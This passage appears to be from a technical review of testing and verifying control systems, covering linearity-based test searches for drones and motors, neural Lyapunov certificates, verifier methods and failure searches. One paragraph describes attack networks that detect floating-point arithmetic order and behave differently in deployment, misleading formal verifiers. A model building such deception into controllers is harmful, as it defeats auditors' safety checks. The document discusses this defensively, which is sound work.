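| 0.6 | 10 s | no | yes | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 s | no | no, too fast | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 10 s | briefly | yes | 0.01 |
| 3.5 | 5 s | at length | no | 0.16 |

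Only the last flight leaves the design scope, and its score is the only one that stands out. In that flight, the altitude climbs to 4.5 when the reference is at 3.5, and the output contains new components at frequencies between 0.02 and 0.4 hertz. The saturation in the third flight is harmless, and that flight's score stays low, as intended.

The third flight also contradicts the first expectation, because it has the same speed as the first flight and a larger amplitude but a lower score. Mandrioli and colleagues attribute the differences among the three low scores to numerical noise. The definition of the score is probably part of the explanation. A square wave has many components smaller than a tenth of its largest one, and these count as new if the drone reproduces them, so a drone that copied the wave perfectly would score 0.09. An engineer can therefore learn very little from differences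 among scores below that level.

The third expectation covers what the score leaves out. Both small waves give a bandwidth of about 0.9 hertz, but the wave of 1.5 gives about 0.6 because a saturated motor limits how quickly the drone can respond. The lower bandwidth would give an engineer who did not know about the saturation a reason to look at that flight again.

### How the search proceeds

The engineers first supply the largest amplitude worth testing, a frequency range from about one tenth to ten times the expected bandwidth, the smallest difference in amplitude that should matter, and the score above which a test counts as outside the scope. The search then has three steps.

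1. It tests sinusoids. At each frequency it repeatedly halves the interval of amplitudes until it finds the largest one that still scores below the threshold. Where this limit differs too much between neighbouring frequencies, it tries another frequency in between.
2. It generates tests below the limit in four shapes (square, sawtooth, triangular and trapezoidal waves). They are spread evenly over the frequencies, but more densely towards the largest amplitudes.
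3. It runs these tests, computes both scores and plots the results on the map. The most informative tests lie along the border between low and high scores.

The limit from the first step is optimistic because a sinusoid has only one frequency component. A square wave of the same amplitude and frequency has more, and may leave the design scope earlier.

The halving procedure relies on the first expectation, which does not always hold. Mandrioli and colleagues argue that when it fails, the limit is too high and the search only runs some unnecessary tests. But the limit could also be too low. If scores rise above the threshold at one amplitude and fall below it again at a larger one, the procedure can stop at the lower crossing, and the search will then never sample larger amplitudes.

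### Thirty thousand simulated tests

The experiment covered seven simulated systems. One was the altitude control of the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone whose simulator the group had earlier compared with real flights. Five were versions of an electric motor that turns to a commanded angle, modelled on laboratory hardware at Lund University and running the same C code. The basic version included actuator and sensor saturation, and each of the others added one more non-linearity. The last system was a model of a light aircraft's altitude control, published by the software company MathWorks.

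| System | Largest amplitude | Frequencies (hertz) | Repetitions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 6 m | 0.1 to 2 | 5 | 1,124 |
| Motor, five versions | one full turn | 0.005 to 3 | 7 | 25,470 |
| Aircraft | 750 m | 0.005 to 0.5 | 10 | 3,593 |

The experiments comprised 30,187 tests. Those for the drone and the aircraft took a few hours on a 2017 laptop, and those for each version of the motor took most of a day. Mandrioli and colleagues set the threshold for the degree of non-linearity at 0.15 because they had seen these systems behave unexpectedly when the output deviated from the reference by about 15%.

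They chose the number of repetitions by running one deliberately extreme test on each system and computing its score from longer and longer stretches of the recording. The score depended heavily on the length. For the basic motor, it was 0.08 after five repetitions and 0.50 after six. For the aircraft, it was 0.14 after eight and 0.17 after nine, which moved the same flight from inside the scope to outside it. The aircraft's score was still rising at ten repetitions. A reported score therefore means little without the length of the test, and some of the aircraft's low scores might have been higher in longer runs.

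Mandrioli and colleagues report that the search produced a wide range of conditions, with actuators at their limits for anywhere from 0% to 95% of a test across the systems. But three of the non-linearities added to the motor appeared to a high degree in nearly every test: Coulomb friction (a constant drag on any movement), a dead zone (in which small commands have no effect) and backlash (the play between gear teeth). They did not push the motor out of its design scope, although they may have made it less accurate. For those versions of the motor, the assumption of linearity was false almost all the time, mostly without consequence, so a search that only counted broken assumptions would have flagged a problem in nearly every test.

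The expectation that larger and faster inputs are always worse failed in two ways. Above about 1 hertz the drone's motors were saturated almost all the time, but many of those tests had low scores. The drone hardly moves in response to the reference at such speeds, so the saturation has little effect on its altitude. A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect for a body of mass 1 with no drag, whose thrust switches between −2 and 2 in time with a sinusoidal reference of amplitude 1. The thrust is always at a limit. The largest new component in the body's position has three times the frequency of the reference, and its size is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so the score falls from 0.06 at 0.2 hertz to 0.002 at 1 hertz. Doubling the reference would halve both scores, because the input component would grow while the thrust stayed within the same limits.

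For the motor, the expectation failed at low frequencies instead. Large, slow references gave higher scores than faster ones of the same size, because a slow reference gives the motor time to turn as far as its sensor can read. Once the sensor saturated, the controller could not bring the motor back into the readable range for the rest of the test. Testing only large, fast inputs would have missed this failure. Mandrioli and colleagues conclude that a search has to cover the whole range of valid inputs.

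Some failures did not raise the degree of non-linearity. In several sawtooth tests the drone hit the ground, which stopped it from following the reference but added no new frequency to its motion, so the main score remained low. The group noticed these flights because they implied a bandwidth below the 0.6 hertz that other shapes gave, contrary to the third expectation. Checking the second expectation also revealed motor tests in which saturation kept the output from following a slow reference, and flights in which the aircraft deviated when a steady climb levelled off. Those deviations were too small, relative to the size of the climb, to affect the main score.

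Other results had no clear explanation. Nearly all the sawtooth tests of the motor scored high, and the measured non-linearities did not explain why. Mandrioli and colleagues suspect that the cause is the large number of frequency components in a sawtooth, perhaps combined with effects they could not measure separately, such as the rounding of sensor readings. The aircraft tracked references of a few tens of metres at frequencies above its bandwidth for larger references. This is a sign of non-linear behaviour, but the group did not know the model well enough to find the cause.

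The experiment shows that the method reaches the edge of the design scope and that its three relations complement one another. It included no competing search and no set of known faults to recover, so it does not show how many faults the method finds compared with another method. Mandrioli and colleagues judged the relations by looking at the plots. They have published the code and the recorded test outputs, so others can redraw the plots and check those judgements without rerunning the tests.

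### Linearity as a check on any input

The first study needed periodic inputs with hand-picked shapes and tested one loop at a time. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024) removed these restrictions in *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). The group presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE, 2026) in Rio de Janeiro in April.

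They start from the premise that engineers write most requirements for simple references. After a sudden step, for instance, a requirement may limit the overshoot (how far the output shoots past its target) and the steady-state error (the gap that remains once it has settled). Neither has a clear meaning when the reference wanders. Engineers can still measure the control error, the average distance between the reference and the output, but it is coarse. In one example, they compare two versions of a drone's altitude controller. One overshoots a step and then settles exactly on target, while the other never overshoots and never quite reaches the target. Both have a control error of 0.23 on a wandering reference.

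The follow-up uses the definition of a linear system to predict the right output. Write G[r] for the output that a reference r produces. If the system is linear and does not change over time, then three equations hold for all references and all numbers α and δ:

- Superposition: G[r₁ + r₂] = G[r₁] + G[r₂]
- Scaling: G[αr] = αG[r]
- Time shift: delaying or advancing r by δ does the same to G[r]

A tester runs a few small, simple references that the system can certainly handle and records the outputs. The tester then adds, scales and shifts these references to make a new one, and applies the same operations to the recorded outputs to get the expected output. Finally, the tester runs the new reference and measures the average distance between the actual and expected outputs. The authors call this distance the MR-falsification degree, where MR stands for metamorphic relation, but it is called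 the linearity gap here.

The one-variable plant from earlier, x′ = x + u with u limited to between −1 and 1, shows how such a test can fail. With the law u = 2(r − x) and a constant reference of 0.3, x rises from 0 and settles at 0.6, and the actuator never saturates. By the scaling relation, a reference of 0.6 should make x settle at 1.2. For the first 2.5 time units the actual output stays within 0.01 of this prediction, so the loop would pass a test that ended then. Then x passes 1.1, where the law requires u below −1. The actuator stays at −1, and x grows without limit, reaching 2 after 4.8 time units.

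The time-shift relation could not have exposed this fault alone, because a saturating actuator's limits do not change over time and the relation holds for it exactly. Shifting is useful in combination with superposition because it lets the tester overlap two manoeuvres in many different ways. However many operations go into a new reference, the tester has to run only the simple references and the final one, since the expected output can be calculated from the outputs of the simple references.

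### Searching for subtle failures

It is easy to make a drone fail by demanding a manoeuvre it was not designed for. Mandrioli and colleagues call this a trivial failure and identify it by a large control error. They look for subtle failures, in which the drone follows its reference reasonably well but not in the way linear theory predicts. For example, it might oscillate slightly and blur the pictures it was sent to take.

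The search for subtle failures uses genetic programming, which evolves small programs. Each program is a recipe for a test, such as "scale this reference by 0.5, shift that one by two seconds, and add them". The search starts by running random recipes. It then makes new ones by replacing parts of a recipe at random (mutation) or swapping parts between two recipes (crossover), favouring those with high fitness. Recipes whose references are nearly identical count as duplicates, so that the search does not settle on one failure and others like it. With 40 generations of up to 80 recipes, a search takes about 2,240 tests on average.

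For a test with linearity gap M and control error C, the fitness is

F = M / b^(c(C − C₀))

where C₀ is the largest acceptable control error and b and c are constants that the engineer tunes. Fitness grows in proportion to the linearity gap and falls exponentially as the control error rises. For the drone, C₀ is 0.15 metres, and the best setting in the authors' trials had b equal to Euler's number e and c equal to 6.66. At C = 0.15 the divisor is 1. At C = 0.30 it is 2.7, so a test with twice the acceptable error needs 2.7 times the linearity gap to do equally well. At C = 0.60 the divisor is 20.

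The formula also rewards tests for staying below the acceptable error, and a test slightly above it loses little fitness, although the authors describe the acceptable error as a constraint. In large failures the output is about equally far from the reference and from the prediction, so M and C are nearly equal. If both equal x, the drone's fitness is x·e^(1 − x/0.15), which is highest at x = 0.15. The search therefore pushes these failures towards the acceptable error, and the average control error in the drone search was indeed 0.16 metres.

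The formula for distance divides the straight-line distance by the number of dimensions, which is three for the drone, so an error of 0.15 metres means the drone is on average 0.45 metres from where it should be. Some of the failures that count as subtle are therefore quite large for a drone that the authors expect to be accurate to within centimetres.

### Comparison with random search

The follow-up tested three simulated systems: the Crazyflie in all three dimensions, with a Kalman filter and eleven controllers working together; an engine whose controller adjusts the throttle to reach a set speed; and the aircraft from the first study. For comparison, the authors generated 3,200 random recipes per system from the same building blocks, the most a genetic search could have used.

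| System | Acceptable control error | Average fitness, random | Average fitness, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 m | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Engine | 75 rpm | 1.84 | 19.77 |
| Aircraft | 2 m | 0.17 | 0.71 |

For the drone, the average linearity gap rose from 0.06 to 0.14. Random recipes already caused some failures in the drone and the aircraft, where the difficulty was avoiding trivial failures. The engine hardly failed under random recipes, with an average control error of 0.49 revolutions per minute. The genetic search raised this error to 42.79, still well below the limit of 75. Ten further searches per system, with different random seeds, gave similar results.

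The comparison leaves little doubt that the genetic search optimizes its fitness function. But the averages include every recipe each method generated, and a working evolutionary search raises such an average by generating more recipes like those that have already succeeded. The number of distinct faults each method found would have been more informative, but the authors did not count them.

Mandrioli and colleagues also examined whether the linearity gap contains information that the control error lacks. Among tests with an acceptable control error, the error accounted for 48% of the variance in the gap for the drone, 50% for the engine and 40% for the aircraft. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, so their claim that the two measures are not correlated is overstated. About half of the variance is unexplained, but some may be noise rather than information about failures.

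Their individual examples are better evidence that the gap is useful:

- The drone lost height between the fourth and eighth seconds of a flight, because it had tilted to move sideways. In other flights it made similar movements without losing height. The loops were disturbing one another, which breaks a different design assumption from the one the search was aimed at.
- The engine overshot its expected speed twice. At those moments it was closer to the reference than the prediction was, so its control error was smaller than it would have been without the fault. The authors expect such bursts of acceleration to cause discomfort and wear.
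- The aircraft oscillated by a small amount for most of a two-minute flight, which did not noticeably increase its control error.

No requirement on overshoot or steady-state error applied to these reference signals, and an engineer who looked only at the control error would probably have passed the engine and the aircraft.

The method may raise false alarms because it gets the expected output by scaling up recordings, which also scales up any noise in them. For example, a deviation of one centimetre becomes 20 metres when multiplied by 2,000. The authors cap the scaling factor for this reason, but the cap still allows a factor of ten in the drone's horizontal directions. A one-centimetre deviation then becomes ten centimetres, close to the average gap of 14 centimetres, so an engineer should look at a flagged flight before calling it a failure.

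### Limits of the two studies

Both studies ran every test in simulation. Such tests can show a drone's motors saturating because the simulator includes that limit, but they cannot show effects that the simulator leaves out. Mandrioli and colleagues recommend including as many details of the real machine as possible, and say that the final implementation would be the ideal place to test. Thousands of runs are seldom practical there. Even in simulation, the follow-up study needed about 60 hours on a laptop for the drone, about another 60 for the engine, and 96 hours on a supercomputer for the aircraft.

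Both searches vary only the reference. Wind gusts and other disturbances also take systems out of their design scope, but Mandrioli and colleagues leave them to future work. Tests with disturbances would need different relations, because a controller should suppress a gust rather than follow it.

How engineers should handle a test outside the scope is debatable. In the first study, Mandrioli and colleagues suggest that engineers can treat such tests as invalid inputs when checking requirements, reasoning that the system will trivially fail them. But by their own definition, a system can leave its scope without violating any requirement. The engine in the follow-up deviated from the predictions of linear theory but still tracked its reference closely enough to meet any reasonable limit on control error. Discarding inputs also assumes that someone can prevent them, which is often impossible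 in open deployment. The other suggestions from Mandrioli and colleagues avoid this problem. Software can reshape a dangerous reference or warn the operator before the controller receives it, and if the scope excludes situations the system should handle, engineers can redesign the system.

The methods also depend on the system being linear by design, as some learned controllers are. The behaviour-cloned network from the earlier example copies a linear law for deviations up to 0.6, and a scaling test would expose its fault. From a starting deviation of 0.25, the network brings the deviation down to 0.09 after one time unit. A starting deviation three times as large, 0.75, should come down to 0.28, but the network outputs zero and the deviation grows to 2.04. The test doesn't require access to the weights, the training data or the actuator readings, but it works only because the network is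 supposed to imitate a linear law. A policy for steering around obstacles need not be linear, so it can break the scaling relation while working as intended.

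## Proofs about neural controllers

Like any test, the scaling test covers only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof can cover a nonlinear policy at every state in a region. The usual method pairs the controller with a certificate, a second function whose checked properties show that the system returns to its target. Researchers now train both as neural networks and check them with a program. The resulting theorem is about a model of the system and has its own assumptions.

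### Level sets and regions of attraction

The classical certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number, much like height above the bottom of a bowl. Write the controlled plant as x′ = f(x), with the controller included in f and the target at zero. In some region D, V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other x in D

The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and engineers can compute it without solving the equations of motion.

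These conditions do not prove that every state in D returns to the target, because the state can leave D while V is still falling, and the conditions don't apply outside D. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) gives the standard remedy of choosing a number c small enough that the level set {V ≤ c} lies inside D. A path that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would first have to rise above c. V keeps falling until the state reaches the target, so the level set is part of the region of attraction.

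For the one-variable plant x′ = x + u, with the control law u = −2x and u limited to between −1 and 1, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function on |x| < 1. Its rate of change, 2x·x′, equals −2x² when |x| ≤ 0.5 and 2|x|(|x| − 1) when 0.5 < |x| < 1, so it is negative everywhere in the region except at the origin. Every set {x² ≤ c} with 0 < c < 1 therefore meets the Lyapunov decrease condition, and together these sets cover the whole region of attraction.

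The behaviour-cloned copy outputs zero beyond 0.6. At x = 0.7, V therefore rises at a rate of 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, so the proof holds only up to 0.6. An auditor who asked for a proof up to 0.95 would find the fault at once, without guessing where the training data ended.

### Training a controller with its certificate

V = x² is an easy guess, but few systems with several variables allow one. Most recent methods train V along with the controller, in a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis:

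1. Start from a rough solution. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, first train the controller to copy a linear-quadratic regulator and then fit a certificate to it.
2. Adjust both networks on a sample of states, penalising every state at which V fails to fall.
3. Search for violations by starting at random states and following the gradient towards larger violations. Add whatever turns up to the sample and train again.
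4. When this search finds nothing, run a checker that covers every state in the region. If it returns a counterexample, add that to the sample and go back to training. If it finds a proof, stop.

For the learned copy, the state 0.7 would enter the sample, and training would change the output there from zero to below −0.7, which is necessary for V to fall.

The loop may never end, and a failure to certify does not show that the controller is unstable, since another certificate might have worked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli build certificates that are positive away from the target for any choice of weights, so the checker only has to prove that they decrease. Their best-performing design, PLNet, certified a pendulum in the first round in all five runs. The other network designs needed five to nine rounds on average, and one failed to finish within 15 minutes in one run.

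Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, base the rough solution on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. A Zubov function is a Lyapunov function that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the exact edge of the region of attraction. One such function adds up the distance from the target along the whole path and squeezes the total into that range:

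W(x₀) = tanh(∫ |x(t)| dt)

In the one-variable example, W is 0.46 when the state starts at 0.5, 0.94 at 0.9 and 0.999 at 0.99. If the state starts at 1 or above, it never returns, so the integral is infinite and W equals 1. A network that approximates W therefore gives a running estimate of where the region ends. Li, Zhong and colleagues use this estimate to draw training states from both sides of the edge, and enlarge the training box to include every state that a returning path passes through.

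They also removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. On a cart that balances a pole, the full method passed the formal check in every run, while training on random states never passed. With the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory converged to the target, but the gradient search still found states at which V rose. A controller can therefore succeed in simulation without having a valid certificate.

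### How the checkers cover every state

A satisfiability solver looks for a state that contradicts the claim, and if it can show that none exists, the claim holds throughout the region. For networks with smooth activation functions, researchers often use dReal. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains that dReal computes guaranteed bounds on V and its rate of change over a whole box of states. If the bounds satisfy the conditions, the conditions hold throughout the box. If not, the solver cuts the box in two and checks each half the same way. When a piece smaller than a set tolerance still fails the check, the solver reports a violation, which may be a false alarm.

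The one-variable example shows why cutting the interval helps. Between x = 0.6 and x = 0.9 the designed law saturates, and the rate of change of V is 2x² − 2x, which lies between −0.48 and −0.18. An interval method bounds the two terms separately. It finds that 2x² lies between 0.72 and 1.62 and −2x between −1.8 and −1.2, so it can only place the sum between −1.08 and 0.42. Because that range includes positive values, it doesn't prove that V decreases. After a cut at 0.75, the upper bound is negative on the lower half but not on the upper half. Cutting the upper half at 0.825 gives a negative upper bound on both of its pieces, which completes the proof for this interval.

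Rewriting the formula can work even better than cutting. In the form 2x(x − 1), the same expression has bounds of −0.72 and −0.12 and passes immediately. The original bounds were loose because the method treated the x in each term as a separate unknown. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) builds its method around this problem. In one small example, rearranging a condition raised its lower bound from −5.75 to −5 and reduced its upper bound from 1.5 to 0, which was just enough to prove the condition.

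Mixed-integer programming turns the check into an optimisation problem, which is to find the state in a given cell from which V rises most in one time step. If the maximum is negative, the cell passes. The method suits ReLU networks, because a variable a that is 0 or 1 can represent exactly whether a unit passes its input on or blocks it. For a unit with input p between −L and U, output z and a spare variable s, the constraints are

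p = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ U·a, 0 ≤ s ≤ L·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces s to zero, so z = p, and setting a = 0 forces z to zero. Each unit whose state is undecided doubles the number of combinations, although the solver can rule out most of these without trying them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace the plant's curves with straight-line bounds above and below, so a positive maximum may again be a false alarm, but a negative maximum is still a proof.

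Bound propagation pushes upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer, without solving an optimisation problem at each step. The bounds are looser, but graphics processors compute them very quickly, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN tighten them by splitting the region into pieces. Li, Zhong and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives in a Lyapunov condition. The extended verifier took 3 to 4 seconds on each of six problems with two state variables, while dReal took between 114 seconds and almost 11 hours.

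All of these methods need much more computation as the number of variables grows. Dividing each axis into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. The methods also work poorly close to the target, where V barely changes and the bounds on any box that contains the target include zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead prove that the state enters a small level set around the target and stays there. In their examples with a formal proof over the whole region, that set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region. Hu and colleagues check the ball around the target separately, using a linear model and a bound on its error.

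Skipping the target can hide a mistake. Li, Zhong and colleagues found that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems did not ensure that the controller holds the system still at the target. One released controller, for a plant whose acceleration equals the command, gave a command of 0.37 at the target, where it should have been zero. The system could not rest there, so the claimed proof of convergence to that point was invalid.

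### What recent proofs cover

The table lists the main results. The areas and volumes are averages over five runs. They depend on each problem's units and actuator limits, so they are not comparable between systems.

| Work | System | State variables | What the check established | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Paths reach a small set around the target | Area 2,947 | 4 s, check only |
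| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | The same | Volume 306 | 21 hours, check only |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Paths never leave a smaller level set | V up to 0.2 | 58 hours, check only |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million sampled paths converged | Volume about 10⁹ | No formal check |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 10 | Paths approach one another, under conditions given below | A box, given below | 11 minutes, training included |
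| Hu and colleagues | Magnetically levitated ball | 3 | Paths reach the target, with one sampled bound | Inside a box reaching 1.5 mm either side of the target gap | Not reported |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Decrease of V, except very near the target | Area 821 | 4 minutes, training included |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Vehicle following a circle | 2 | The same | Area 24 | 3 minutes, training included |

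The full Lyapunov proofs cover systems with at most four variables. For the planar drone, Li, Zhong and colleagues proved that paths starting in a certain level set remain there, but not that they converge. For the twelve-variable drone, longer searches kept finding states at which the Lyapunov function V rose, so V was not a valid certificate, although every sampled path converged.

Harapanahalli and colleagues handle a system with ten variables by proving a different property, contraction. In a contraction region, the distance between any two paths shrinks at a guaranteed rate, provided that the paths and the shortest line between them stay in the region. This suits a drone that has to follow a moving reference, because the reference is one of the paths. To check the property over a piece of the region, they bound every entry of a 10-by-10 matrix. A theorem from 1994 lets them test 1,024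 extreme cases instead of more than 10³⁰. The checked region extends 10 units from the centre along each position axis and allows roll and pitch of up to 22.5°.

The guarantee holds only if paths stay in the region, which Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove. Some of their simulated paths left it, although the controller brought them back. They give a simple sufficient condition, which is that if the reference stays at least R from the region's edge, the guarantee covers every start within R/√50 of the reference. The 50 comes from the limits they set on how the measure of distance may vary. For a drone hovering at the centre, the nearest edge is the limit on roll and pitch, so R is 0.39 radians. The condition then covers starts within 0.056 of the reference, counting one unit of position the same as one radian. A more careful calculation might well cover more, but the guaranteed starts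 may be a tiny part of the box that the check covered. The proof also puts no limits on the commands, so it allows commands that real motors cannot carry out.

Hu and colleagues estimate the plant's equations from recorded data. Their method requires a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations, and recordings varied enough to determine each coefficient. If the recordings are noisy, it also requires a bound on the noise. For the levitated ball, 50 samples were enough.

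One step in their argument is weaker than a proof. The analysis near the target needs an upper bound on how sharply the equations curve, but they use the largest value found among densely sampled points, and the true maximum could be higher. For the ball, the argument fails if it is more than 54% higher. Another example, a chaotic system of three equations, has an eightfold margin. However, the proof for that system covers only starting points within 1 of the target along each axis, while the chaotic motion circles around two points about 30 away.

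### Certified regions and true ones

None of these works measures the whole true region of attraction, so exactly how much of it the certificates leave out is unknown. Hu and colleagues give some indirect evidence, but no ratio. They plot the set where V decreases, find it larger than the certified level set, and conclude that the true region is larger too. This conclusion is plausible but does not follow, because a state can leave the set while V is falling.

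Ledesma Martin and Pauli provide a firmer bound. They first proved that V decreases throughout a square box of the pendulum's states, with an area of 576. With PLNet, the largest level set that fitted inside the box had an average area of 132, or 23% of the box. Without changing the trained networks, they then extended the check outwards ring by ring until it failed, which raised the certified area to 821. The first certificate therefore covered at most about 16% of their model's true region of attraction.

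Part of the loss is geometric, because the level set has to fit inside the box even if V decreases everywhere in it. A round level set fills at most 79% of a square, 31% of a four-dimensional cube, 8% of a six-dimensional one and 0.03% of a twelve-dimensional one. Other shapes can fill more of the box, and the choice of certificate has a large effect on the certified area. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied how much PLNet could stretch distances, the pendulum's certified area ranged from 232 to 1,511, with one run per setting. For the vehicle, a plain quadratic V gave an expanded area of 56, compared with 24 for PLNet. A small certified region may therefore be due more to the certificate than to the controller.

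Enlarging the region also means relying on the model in more states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli approximate the pendulum in time steps of 0.05 seconds, holding its speed constant within each step. The expanded box reaches 28 radians per second on average, and at that speed the pendulum turns through about 80° in a single step. The proof is correct for the stepped model, but the torque from gravity on a real pendulum would change considerably during that turn.

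### Adding a disturbance

The one-variable example shows what happens to a correct certificate when the machine meets something the model left out. Let a gust w, which can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2, push on the plant:

x′ = x + u + w

Without the gust, V = x² certifies the designed law for |x| up to 0.95, where V falls at a rate of 0.095. With w = 0.2, the rate at x = 0.95 becomes 2 × 0.95 × (0.95 − 1 + 0.2) = 0.285, so V now rises. If the gust persists, the deviation follows

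x(t) = 0.8 + 0.15e^t

It passes 1 after 0.29 time units and is then beyond recovery, even if the gust stops.

To include the gust in the proof, V has to fall under the worst value of w, which means

2x(x + u) + 0.4|x| < 0

For the designed law, this holds when |x| is between 0.2 and 0.8. The safe set shrinks from |x| below 1 to |x| below 0.8. The conclusion is also weaker, because a steady gust can hold the state 0.2 away from the target, so the proof shows only that the state settles within 0.2 of zero. The original certificate was correct for a plant without wind, but a start at 0.95 is no longer safe when there is wind.

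The behaviour-cloned copy keeps all of its safe set because its limit of 0.6 is already below 0.8. A disturbance can therefore remove much of a controller's large certified region while leaving a worse controller's region unchanged.

Hu and colleagues account for worst-case errors in one of their proofs. They add errors of up to 0.01 to recordings of a pendulum and require V to fall for every model consistent with the data. Their bound on the total error grows with the square root of the number of samples, so more data made the proof harder to obtain, though they still succeeded with 1,000 samples. The errors affect only the recordings, and the pendulum is undisturbed once the controller is running. The other three works also leave out disturbances during operation, and in all four the controller receives exact readings of every state variable. A bound on real gusts or sensor errors has to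 come from measurement, and a runtime monitor can check whether the bound still holds.

### Exact arithmetic and deployed networks

Most proofs describe a network as a mathematical function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Common 32-bit floating-point numbers carry 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose a unit adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, but a processor that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. Graphics processors often reorder additions for speed, and the order can differ between machines or software versions.

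A network could use such a unit as a switch, applying the control law u = −2x when the sum is 1 and doing nothing when it is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would certify the network, yet the deployed version might never issue a command. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that this is a practical weakness. It argues that even rigorous bounds on a network's exact output need not bound the output that a particular machine computes. Its attack networks detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and they misled every verifier tested.

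The solver tolerance in Hu and colleagues' work limits how finely dReal divides the region. It does not address this problem, because the solver's formula still contains the exact network.

If nobody designed the network to deceive, rounding is usually a much smaller concern than wind, and an auditor can treat it as one more disturbance. If rounding changes the push by at most ε, the safe set of the one-variable plant ends at 1 − ε instead of 1. Rounding the push itself to 32 bits moves that limit by less than a ten-millionth, and storing it in 8 bits, as cheap hardware may do, moves it by about 0.004. Errors can accumulate over many layers, so someone has to bound ε for the actual network, and the certificate needs enough margin to absorb it. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who may have built in its worst rounding error on purpose, the auditor has to check the arithmetic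 of the deployed version, including the order of operations.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Papers like these typically leave some conditions unstated, according to the survey by Li and colleagues, whose formula for linking models to machines appeared earlier. They collected 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by reading each paper for explicit claims and the conditions attached to them, looking for wording such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They then sorted the assumptions under 14 labels, revising the labels until new cases fitted, and two people coded a sample of 10% to 20% to check consistency.

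An assumption could carry several labels. Of the 637 labels in total, 53.8% concerned the model. This share consisted of 35.5% for the model's form, 14.3% for its accuracy, and about 4% for the two labels specific to neural networks. Sensing and perception accounted for another 8.5%. When papers stated a neural assumption, it was usually a property imposed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most guarantees about systems with networks treated the network like any other smooth function.

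Li and colleagues point out that when such a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. The behaviour-cloned copy is a simple example. A paper that described it only as a controller satisfying u = −2x would omit the key fact that this description stops holding beyond 0.6.

The shares are descriptive and deserve some caution, because the sample favours papers with explicit guarantees, the labelling involved judgement, and the broad label for a model's form may cover assumptions that belonged under narrower labels. Some authors may also have checked conditions that they left out for lack of space, but a reader relying on a guarantee can use only the published conditions.

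The survey's reporting recommendations go beyond the starting sets, noise bounds and operating domains mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues also want papers to state limits on delay and missing readings, the lowest detection rate that the guarantee can tolerate from a perception system, and a bound on how fast a network's output can change. Benchmarks should include versions in which only the network differs. For uncertainty, they recommend separating the luck of data collection from the luck of a particular run, and they propose a template:

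Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs [the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

A probabilistic guarantee with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 means that if engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting controllers would satisfy the guaranteed property in at least 99% of their runs. A fixed bound such as |w| ≤ 0.2 doesn't include these probabilities. If the bound comes from a month of wind measurements, readers also need to know how often stronger gusts are likely to occur.

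## Failure searches on learned policies

Full stability proofs for neural controllers have so far covered systems with at most four state variables, and they require equations for the plant. A robot arm that works from camera images has too many variables and no equations simple enough for such a proof. Testers instead run the system, usually in simulation, and search for inputs that make it violate a stated requirement. A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) counts this practice, called requirement falsification, among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification.

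### Turning a requirement into a number

A search works much better if it can tell a near miss from a comfortable pass. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. It joins simple comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and adds time operators such as "always" and "eventually", each covering a stated interval. Every STL formula has a robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it:

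- For a comparison, the robustness at one moment is the margin. For |x| ≤ 0.5 it is 0.5 − |x|.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Take the one-variable plant again, x′ = x + u with u between −1 and 1, and require that the error stays below 0.5 from time 1 to time 3. With G for "always" (globally), the formula and its robustness ρ are

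G[1,3] (|x| ≤ 0.5), ρ = min over 1 ≤ t ≤ 3 of (0.5 − |x(t)|)

The table gives ρ for the designed law u = −2x and for the behaviour-cloned copy, which outputs zero beyond 0.6.

| Start | Designed law | Learned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
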